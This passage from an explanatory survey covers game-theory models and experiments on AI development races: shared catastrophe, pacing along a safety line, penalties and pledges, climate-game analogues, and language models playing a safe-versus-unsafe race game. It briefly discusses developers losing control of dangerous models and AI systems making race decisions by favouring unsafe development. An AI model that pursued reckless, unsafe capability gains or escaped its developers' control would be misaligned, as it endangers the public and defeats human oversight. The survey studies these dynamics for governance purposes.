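A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If a loser's misaligned AI can still cause a catastrophe, pausing may be the best choice whatever the other side does. The two results differ because they assume the dangers combine in different ways. A state that joins the race partly replaces its rival's risk with its own if the dangers average out, but creates a second way for everyone to die if they add up. Two developers that both run powerful systems look more like the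 second case, since a safe system at one company does not correct a dangerous one at another unless somebody uses the safe system for defence.

A race with a big lead may also be more dangerous than the formula *D*/*e* suggests. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the state behind is only moderately hostile or not very capable, it waits until it has caught up. But when hostility is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version. In the 2013 model, a team that is far behind can do no harm because it can't win. A real team in that position could still release an unsafe system. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* took more risks when they were behind.

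### More than one winner

Several companies now sell frontier AI at the same time, which does not fit well with models where the race ends when one team finishes. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), every player can bring a product to market. Each chooses how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser restraint makes the product stronger, but if any player goes past a hidden threshold, which is the same for all players, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

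Only the least restrained player affects the risk, so a player that is more careful gives up market share without reducing the risk. All the players therefore end up as reckless as the one that most wants to win. Polborn uses Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, as an example of how much someone might want to win. When Compton first heard that a bomb might ignite the oceans, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any such risk, so he would have given victory a value of zero. Later he was willing to proceed if the chance of ignition was below about three in a million.

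In this model, catastrophe is most likely with two competitors and becomes less likely as more join. A player with many rivals gains less from a small improvement than a player with one, but would lose just as much in a catastrophe. Suppose the players value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and the risk rises steadily as they loosen their restraints. If a product that is 10% stronger beats a single rival 57% of the time, Polborn's formula gives a 6.7% chance of catastrophe with two players and 2.6% with ten. If the same advantage wins 95% of the time, the figures are 42% and 21%.

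This result depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that all developers share the same hidden line. If their systems had different flaws, each new developer would add another chance of disaster, as in the unilateralist's curse. The second is that the players settle on the safest outcome that none of them wants to leave. Polborn points out that maximum recklessness is always stable too, because a player gains nothing by being careful if the others aren't. Rivals who distrust each other could easily settle on that outcome instead.

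A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached the opposite conclusion about competition in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In their model, companies race to be first to AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed, and the result is more dangerous. The assumption of a fixed total fits AI fairly well while chips are scarce, but less well if the excitement of a race brings in new money. The model also returns to the assumption that only one company can win.

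In the model, when there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Below that number, giving each company more resources can make AGI safer, because companies spend some of them on safety, but above it, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A government that wanted to restrict computing power would therefore need to know whether the number of companies was above or below this threshold. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how the price of computing power changes what competitors spend on safety.

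Wioletta Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), where she works, explains that a company may race towards something it expects to be harmful because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about a race with a single winner, in which the shared harm drops out of each side's calculation.

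A numerical example shows when the harm cancels out of a company's decision to race. Suppose winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% whoever builds AGI. A company with an even chance of winning gains 0.45 by racing, and the possible catastrophe doesn't affect its choice because the risk is the same whether or not it races. But if staying out would reduce the risk from 10% to 9%, the company's expected loss would fall by 1, which is more than the 0.45 it would gain by racing. The harm therefore cancels out only if one company's restraint has almost no effect on the total danger. A small company can reasonably believe that about itself, but it is harder for one of the two or three leaders to believe, especially if its rivals would respond by slowing down.

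According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise like that would only help the rival. To be convincing, the promise has to be one that the company can't quietly break when it falls behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to measure three parts of the incentive to race separately: impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize.

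### Better safety tools

*GovAI's Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from a research group on AI governance, models what happens if alignment researchers make safety easier and share their methods with everyone. The worry is risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks.

In the 2013 model, giving both teams a tool that halves the chance of disaster at every level of precaution can raise the overall chance from zero to 40%. This happens when the lead is still 0.2 and enmity is 0.2. Without the tool, the leader takes every precaution, because the team behind would have to accept a 20% risk to overtake it and would gain nothing by doing so. With the tool, the same shortcut carries only a 10% risk, so it is worth taking. The leader has to cut its own safety in response, and the two keep undercutting each other until the team behind has no precautions left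 to drop. The leader ends up at a safety level of 0.2, where the chance of disaster is 40% even with the tool. The tool does help when the teams are bitter enemies, reducing the chance from 80% to 40% at an enmity of 1 with the same lead.

Polborn's example with steadily rising risk falls between these extremes. If a tool halves the danger at every level of restraint, the players loosen their restraints twice as far, provided they have room to, and the chance of catastrophe stays the same.

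By contrast, a tool that makes precautions quicker lowers the risk in the 2013 model. If each precaution slows a developer half as much, the leader can be twice as safe for the same loss of speed. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60% at an enmity of 1, and from 60% to 20% at an enmity of 0.5. So software that finishes a month of safety tests in a day should make a race safer, while a filter that catches most of a careless developer's mistakes might just encourage carelessness. Many real tools would have both effects to some degree.

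*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough and that people also need to think about how to deploy and govern it. Safety work that also improves the product, such as training on human feedback, is an exception, because developers will do it no matter how intense the race is.

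## Models of repeated choice: when rivals hold back

When developers choose their speed repeatedly, a company that speeds up now may lead a rival to speed up later. This gives the company a reason to hold back that it would not have in a one-off race.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two developers play the prisoner's dilemma once a year, with no fixed end. Each gets *R* = 3 if both are careful and *P* = 1 if both go fast. If only one goes fast, it gets *T* = 5 and the careful one gets *S* = 0. Both follow a rule that economists call grim trigger, under which each developer is careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast forever.

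How well this works depends on their patience. Say a developer values a payoff next year at *δ* times the same payoff now, where *δ* is between 0 and 1. If it stays careful, it gets *R* every year, which is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. If it goes fast, it gets *T* this year and *P* in every later year, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Staying careful is at least as good if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*),

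which comes to 2/4, or 0.5. The numerator is what the developer gains in the year it cheats, and the denominator is how far its payoff drops once the other responds. The numbers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use for the prisoner's dilemma also give 0.5.

A company that discounts the future at 12% a year has a *δ* of about 0.89, which meets this condition if the race is certain to continue. But *δ* also has to cover the chance that there is no next round. If somebody has a 50% chance of winning the race for good each year, *δ* falls to about 0.45 and the threat no longer works. If both developers know which round is the last, neither has a reason to be careful in it, so neither has a reason to be careful in the round before, and so on back to the start. If cheating takes two years to come to light, the cheat collects *T* twice, and the developers need a higher *δ*, of at least 0.71.

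Patient developers can still end up racing. With a *δ* of 0.8, two developers who follow grim trigger get 15 each over the whole game, and two who always go fast get 5 each. If one follows grim trigger and the other always goes fast, the first gets 4 and the second gets 9. Repetition has therefore turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each developer does best to follow grim trigger if it expects the other to, and to always go fast if it doesn't.

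### Pacing along a safety line

Each round of a repeated game starts afresh, whereas AI capabilities accumulate. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can each change their speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A company's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or of institutions' preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, so it improves more slowly than capability does at full speed.

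A disaster can happen only when the more capable company is above the safety line. The risk can grow as the gap between that company's capability and the line widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate exp(*aA* − *bB*). Its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but *a* is larger than *b*, so both earn more if they advance together.

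Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both companies always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a company that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, but then it waits for its rival or for safety to catch up. Companies that are level with each other race up to the safety line and then move along it at speed *g*. If they are already above the line, they pause, unless they are so far above it that waiting isn't worthwhile.

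If both companies pace along the line, their profits grow at *g*(*a* − *b*) a year. With a discount rate of *r*, this is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)) times their current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow at *a* − *b* but a disaster may end them, which makes racing worth 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*). Here *h* is the effective hazard, the constant yearly risk that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising, risk. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing if

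*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

The threshold is 5% a year if the risk is constant, *a* − *b* is 0.10, *g* is 0.5 and the discount rate is 0.12.

| Yearly risk of disaster above the line | Value if both pace | Value if both race |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14.3 | 20 |
| 5% | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 8% | 14.3 | 10 |

At a risk of 3% a year, the chance of a disaster within 20 years is about 45%. Both companies still prefer to race, because they count a disaster only as lost profit, while everyone else bears the other losses. Since neither company prefers pacing, they have no coordination problem for an agreement to solve. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the companies cared about the losses to society.

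Companies also accept more risk when their profits grow faster. If racing together made their profits grow by 50% a year instead of 10%, the risk threshold would be 25% a year. Profits can't grow like that forever, and the formulas only work if the discount rate is higher than the growth rate. But during a boom, companies may well want to slow down, even together, only if the risk is very high.

### Why racing can persist when both would rather pace

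The table compares outcomes in which both companies do the same thing, but each company controls only its own speed. Let *a* be 0.20 and *b* be 0.10, and let the risk be 8% a year. If one company would keep pacing whatever happened, the other could race alone and get 20, which is more than the 14.3 it gets when both pace. If the first company would respond at once by racing too, the other would get only 10. So at this risk both companies keep pacing because each expects the other to respond to racing by racing too.

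Fudenberg and Koh show that when companies can see each other's capabilities immediately, pacing is an equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither company gains by abandoning on its own) whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. It may not be the only equilibrium, though. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − *g*)*a* of yearly growth, compared with only (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) if the rival slows down too. In the example, slowing down is worthwhile above a risk of 5% if both companies do it, but only above 10% if the leader does it alone.

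| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Below 5% | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 10% | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Above 10% | Pacing, but not racing |

Between the cutoffs, a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is exactly on the safety line and the follower is slightly behind. If the follower will start pacing once it has caught up, the leader does best to let it catch up. If the follower will never stop racing, the leader gets 0.3448 from racing straight away and 0.3396 from slowing down until the follower draws level. That 1.5% difference is enough to make the leader race, so the companies race until a disaster instead of staying safe.

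The leader has to accept losing its lead, which would be hard for a company and perhaps harder for a government. The follower is right to hurry. In this model only the frontier creates danger, so the follower does no harm while it is behind, and the sooner it catches up, the less the leader loses by waiting.

Cooperation that benefits both companies could also endanger everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is between the cutoffs and future profits matter enough, both companies can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

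Faster progress on safety makes pacing more attractive, because the companies give up less growth by staying on the line. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall to 2% and 4%. But research that makes being above the line less dangerous can have the opposite effect. If such research cuts the yearly risk from 8% to 4% while *g* stays at 0.5, pacing stops being an equilibrium, and two companies that had been taking no risk start taking a 4% risk each year.

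### Late pauses and hidden models

Pausing once capabilities are above the safety line still carries risk, because they remain dangerous until safety catches up. If the risk is 8% a year, the chance of disaster during a two-year pause is about 15%.

A pause can also come too late to make sense to the companies. In the example, two companies that are level will pause if safety can catch up within about three years. If it would take longer, they do better to keep racing, because pausing would mean years of danger without any growth in profits. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies cannot lower the danger by withdrawing released models, though real developers could. Withdrawing them would make a late pause less risky but more expensive.

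Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that speeds up gets a head start. In a version of the model with hidden capabilities, each company's newest work stays private for a fixed time before release. Between the two cutoffs, pacing is then an equilibrium only if this delay is short enough. In the example, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about 11 years at a risk of 8%, three years at 6% and 17 months at 5.5%. These delays are long because growth in the example is slow. If all the yearly rates were ten times higher, the three-year limit would fall to less than four months.

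In Armstrong and colleagues' model, ignorance could make a race safer, but the teams choose only once, so they cannot use what they see to deter each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models. They also assume that these models cause no harm before release. But a company that uses a dangerous model for its own research could lose control of it before release. Secrecy would then add risk directly, as well as making restraint harder.

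### Waiting for the other company to stop

In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both indicated they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why companies with such preferences might still keep developing AI. In their model of two companies, a company that stops can never restart, but it keeps earning money from what it has built. The danger comes from developing AI and ends as soon as both companies have stopped.

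Two companies that can immediately see each other stop won't race forever, provided the danger eventually outweighs the profit from further progress. If one company has stopped and another year of development would raise the other's profits by 20%, the remaining company carries on while the yearly risk is below 20% and stops once it is higher. Its rival can predict this, so the rival isn't afraid to be the first to stop once the risk passes 20%. The companies stop in time to protect their profits, but 20% a year is probably far more risk than the public would accept.

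When each company learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, each would rather stop second. Both may race until disaster if the delay is long enough. If it is short enough, they always stop eventually, but on average they overshoot roughly in proportion to the delay.

The outcome also depends on trust. Suppose each company thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. When this suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, the companies may either stop immediately or race to the end. Faster monitoring then reduces what a company loses by stopping first, because the rival finds out sooner, but it also reduces what a company loses by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore undo an agreement to stop together, while a large one makes it workable again.

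### Waiting to learn

States might also hold back because they expect to understand a technology better later. In a 2022 draft, Stafford and colleagues model two states whose knowledge grows at unpredictable times. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. If it knows enough, it can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk and win. Waiting is therefore valuable, as long as the other state doesn't reach that level first.

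A state that is sure to lose if it waits has little reason to hold back. Let *e* be its enmity, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as in the 2013 model. If *q* is the chance that deploying now settles the race, through either victory or disaster, the state gains by deploying as long as the risk of disaster is below *e* × *q*. If *q* is 50%, it accepts a risk of up to 30% when its enmity is 0.6, but only 15% when its enmity is 0.3. A state that still hopes to catch up has more to lose by deploying now.

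A leader may also deploy early to end the race before a reckless, hostile and fairly capable laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries might make such a race safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against generalizing too far from this, and think reducing enmity may work better.

Safety research can backfire here too. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version if it carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, only the lagging state waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the lagging state catches up, both deploy the weaker, safer version. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore remove both states' reason to wait. These figures describe the safest equilibrium, and rivals who expect the worst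 of each other may not reach it.

### When penalties help

The rivals in these models think ahead. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead assume that developers tend to copy whoever is doing well. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one and spends nothing on precautions, but with probability *p* it loses everything it has gained. The first to finish wins a large prize, and developers who finish together share it.

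In a short race, where the prize is worth far more than what developers earn along the way, all of them would do better being safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Below that, the extra speed is worth the risk to them. But safe behaviour spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 is there because an unsafe developer's winnings against the two kinds of rival add up to three times a safe developer's. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

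If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, developers would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway.

Reciprocity doesn't solve this. If a developer starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move, an unsafe rival gains half a step before the developer responds and stays ahead until the finish. Han and colleagues find that safe developers and those that reciprocate do much better in a long race, where income along the way matters more than the prize.

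*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe developers can punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, for instance by reporting them or refusing to work with them. Punishing also slows the punisher, but when the penalty is strong enough to bring both to a halt, developers who punish have the advantage over unsafe ones at any risk above 33%. When punishment slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little, it also discourages unsafe development when the risk is below 33%, where developers would do better to take the risk. Helping safe rivals work faster avoids this problem, though it usually reduces unsafe behaviour less. Han and colleagues therefore prefer such rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and penalties when it is clearly high.

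*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes pledges as a way around the problem. In its model, two developers can promise each other to be safe, and only those who break the promise face a penalty. A developer that wants to take risks can refuse to sign. This works at low risk because developers who take risks openly go unpunished. It also works at higher risk, because developers who sign are careful only if their rival signs too, so refusing to sign brings no advantage over them. If penalties are weak, some developers sign and cheat.

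The low-risk zone in these models reflects only the risk to developers. A technology with a 30% chance of disaster is worth hurrying because the developer would lose only its own gains. Han and colleagues find the same thresholds when competitors share the damage, but they leave out harm to bystanders. If a disaster also harmed the public by ten times the value of the prize, hurrying would be worthwhile only below a risk of about 3%. Penalties that slow useful work are therefore a reasonable worry for ordinary products, but much less of one for systems that humans might lose control of.

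### Conditions for restraint

Restraint can last without outside enforcement only if the rivals would rather all hold back than all race. Whether they would depends on how much danger they see and whose losses they count. A company that would have to pay for harm to others, or a government that answers to the people at risk, should want to slow down at a lower level of danger than a company that cares only about profits.

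Rivals also have to notice a breach while they can still respond to it. Recursive self-improvement could make this much harder. If a few months of hidden work were enough for a decisive lead, even a patient company would have no reason to fear what its rival might do next year.

Even when restraint is worthwhile and breaches are visible, racing can remain stable, as it does between the two cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Rivals then need a reason to expect each other to hold back, such as a promise they would be penalized for breaking. They also need a way to deal with a laggard. If only frontier systems are dangerous, the leader can wait while the laggard catches up, but if the laggard is willing to deploy a system it doesn't understand, the leader's waiting may not prevent a disaster.

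## Experiments with people and language models

These conditions for restraint come from equations that describe rivals pursuing their own payoffs. To test whether people behave that way, researchers pay volunteers to play similar games. They have also had language models play, and run exercises in which people act as governments and AI companies. Few of these studies are about AI races, so some of the most useful evidence comes from games about climate change.

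### A race between two players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and put them in pairs. Each player ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice and progress. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

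The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Unsafe development also paid slightly more in every round, but a winner who had chosen it could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. The player who came second got no prize but could not suffer a setback.

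Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before they collected data, and both failed. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but about 56% of choices were Unsafe in both groups. They also measured people's taste for risk beforehand by asking each person to pick one of six gambles. They expected this measure to predict how often people chose Unsafe, but it did not.

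The group with a 10% maximum, which was added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. Simple tests suggest that the difference is real, but it is not significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and for paired players' influence on each other. Nationality could matter because 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

The scoring may explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win the prize. With a maximum of 60%, that choice carries a risk of about 7%. It raises a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 103, or to about 99 with a maximum of 90%. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, playing Safe earns about 5 points, while always choosing Unsafe earns an average of 27 with a maximum of 60% and 7 with a maximum of 90%. Anyone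 who cared only about the money had a reason to take some risk in every group, so the high rate of Unsafe play is not a sign that people are reckless.

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than successful predictions, because anyone who looks at enough patterns will find some by chance. The clearest pattern was that players seemed to copy each other. In the main analysis, which covers 338 people, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if a rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round (a coefficient of about 0.6). Someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would have had a chance of about 65%.

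The type of analysis registered in advance allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout the race, and it lowers the coefficient to 0.28, with a p-value of 0.057. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players simply preferred Unsafe.

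The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker still. Being ahead predicted less Unsafe play in one version of the main analysis (p = 0.048), but not in another that left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Both results apply only to rounds after both players chose Safe. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, leaders are estimated to take slightly more risk. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting these associations as causal.

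The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. To test that, some players would have to develop the technology alone, with the same risks and rewards.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave this game to seven language models, each of which played 30 races against itself. The table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe. The figures for people leave out the first round.

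| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models came from Anthropic. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe in 22% of the first five rounds overall.

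GPT-5.4-nano is close to the human average, but people varied more than most of the models did. Some people nearly always played Safe and others nearly always played Unsafe, whereas most of the models kept to a narrow range. When Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it barely predicted the choices of GPT-5-nano, which depended more on whether the model was ahead or behind.

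The comparison of diversity is uneven, though, because it is between 340 different people and one model that played 60 times (twice in each race). A single person who played 60 times might show just as little variety.

Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the models' prompt, with six levels from very cautious to very fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious level to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, by contrast, measured taste for risk had almost no connection with play. But a prompt is closer to an order than to a character trait, and people might also have played differently if somebody had told them to be bold.

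It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race after a round only 22% of the time and correctly calculated an expected payoff only 17% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but without the same test nobody can tell whether they chose strategically or just reacted to the words "Safe" and "Unsafe".

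Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 83% and 87% of the time. Theorists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, and these results do not settle the question, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt.

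Two companies might let AI systems decide how fast to develop their next models. If the systems behaved as they did in this game, two copies of Claude Opus 5 would both hold back when the risk was high, without any agreement, while two copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would mostly race. The choice of model could therefore matter more than the size of the risk. A line in the prompt could too, and a company could change that line as soon as it fell behind, without its rival seeing it. Delegating the decision would not remove the fear that drives the race, because the people who write the prompt would still feel it. In real decisions about safety, the safe option also isn't labeled.

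### When everyone shares the loss

In both studies, a setback hurt only the winner. If an AI company lost control of its system, its rivals and everyone else could suffer too. Sharing the risk might make players more careful, because they would be endangering others, or less careful, because playing Safe would no longer protect them from a reckless rival.

Researchers have studied shared losses mostly with climate change in mind. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which students played in groups of six, each starting with €40. Over ten rounds, they could pay some of it into a common account. If the account reached €120, an average of €20 each, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they faced a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything, depending on the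 version of the game. Five of ten groups reached the target at a 90% risk, one of ten at 50%, and none at 10%.

Only some of these failures were failures to cooperate. A student who paid a fair share kept €20. In a group where nobody paid anything, each student would have kept €36 on average at a risk of 10%, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. At 10%, the students were better off ignoring the target and would have had no reason to sign an agreement to meet it. At 90%, all of them would have gained by meeting it, but half the groups still fell short.

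The 50% mark comes from the game's rules, under which caution cost each student half of what they had at stake. If it had cost a twentieth, it would have been worth paying for at any risk above 5%. Two people who agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe can therefore still disagree about slowing down, if one thinks that it would mean giving up more or that there is less to lose.

Milinski's students knew exactly how much their group had to pay, but nobody knows how capable AI can become before humans lose control of it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the effect of such uncertainty on 400 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member. In the basic version, every member lost €15 unless the group bought at least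 150 chips. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but the pledges were not binding.

Other versions left the size of the loss uncertain (between €10 and €20), or the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), or both. After the students had bought their chips, they watched a computerised wheel pick the unknown values.

| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips bought |
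|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

The students' incentives explain this. When the threshold is known to be 150, students who trust each other to contribute have reason to contribute themselves. A student whose group has already promised 135 chips can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. When the threshold is unknown, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets €0.05 back, but once the cheap chips are gone the next one costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole. Each student would go home with €30 if everybody bought all their chips, and with €16 if nobody bought any.

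Not knowing the threshold also made students less likely to keep their pledges. When the threshold was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when only the threshold was unknown, 82% bought fewer. Students in the group where only the threshold was unknown also proposed higher targets than the others did, even though their groups bought about half as many chips.

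A follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that groups could cooperate only if the range of uncertainty about the tipping point was narrower than a certain width. The behaviour of the students in the experiment changed sharply around that width. Research that narrowed down where AI becomes dangerous could therefore help developers to hold back together, even if it never found the exact point.

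A government could also set a threshold itself, for example by banning training runs above a certain size. But the students cooperated because crossing their threshold cost them €15. A legal limit that developers consider arbitrary would need penalties to have the same effect. Some developers also doubt that any dangerous threshold exists, and Barrett and Dannenberg did not test that kind of doubt. Those developers are more like Milinski's students with a 10% risk, who had little reason to pay.

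*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a later experiment in which groups that shared a risk did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Communication helped cooperative players keep investing when their group had fallen behind, but it had no effect on players who were determined to let others pay.

But these games have no prize for coming first. A student who paid more than the others lost a few euros, but this gave nobody a lasting lead. The temptation to defect is probably greater in an AI race, so the groups that succeeded in these experiments may give too hopeful a picture. None of the experiments described here combines a prize for the winner with a catastrophe for everyone.

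### Role-playing governments and companies

Laboratory games also leave out spying, elections and war, all of which come up in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play exercise about the next decade or so of AI development. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. On each turn, a team divides up its research effort and takes up to two policy actions. These can be almost anything, and the team can keep them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

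Most games had between 8 and 12 players. Groups from AI companies played four times, and other groups came from think tanks, insurance companies and university courses. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI risk.

In the games, the companies usually raced. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Teams repeatedly stole each other's models and research secrets. The players tended to form an American bloc and a Chinese one, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI. Companies rarely cooperated unless a government partnered with them or nationalised them. Deception was common even after the teams had agreed to slow down. In almost all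 the games that ended well, rivals had found some way to coordinate.

Playing the games also made the facilitators more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China "winning" it, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They came to think that a good outcome often requires this kind of agreement between governments with opposing ideologies. In the terms of the 2013 model, such an agreement would reduce enmity, because each side would have less to fear from the other's success.

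The games are weak evidence about a real race, however, partly because they are meant to teach players about catastrophic risk as well as to explore possible futures. The rules also start everyone in conditions that resemble a race. Three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it, judged the results of players' actions, and then wrote the paper with one colleague who had not run any games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators may have pushed the stories in particular directions. The facilitators had completed a standard form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the account depends on memory. They had also been comparing notes for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent observers would be.

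The games are more useful for finding possibilities that the formal models miss. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that falls behind can only cut its safety or let the leader win. Teams of players who were free to do anything thought of stealing the leader's work or attacking the leader. This doesn't show how likely a real government is to do either, but anyone planning an agreement should consider both.

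### Students, online workers and chief executives

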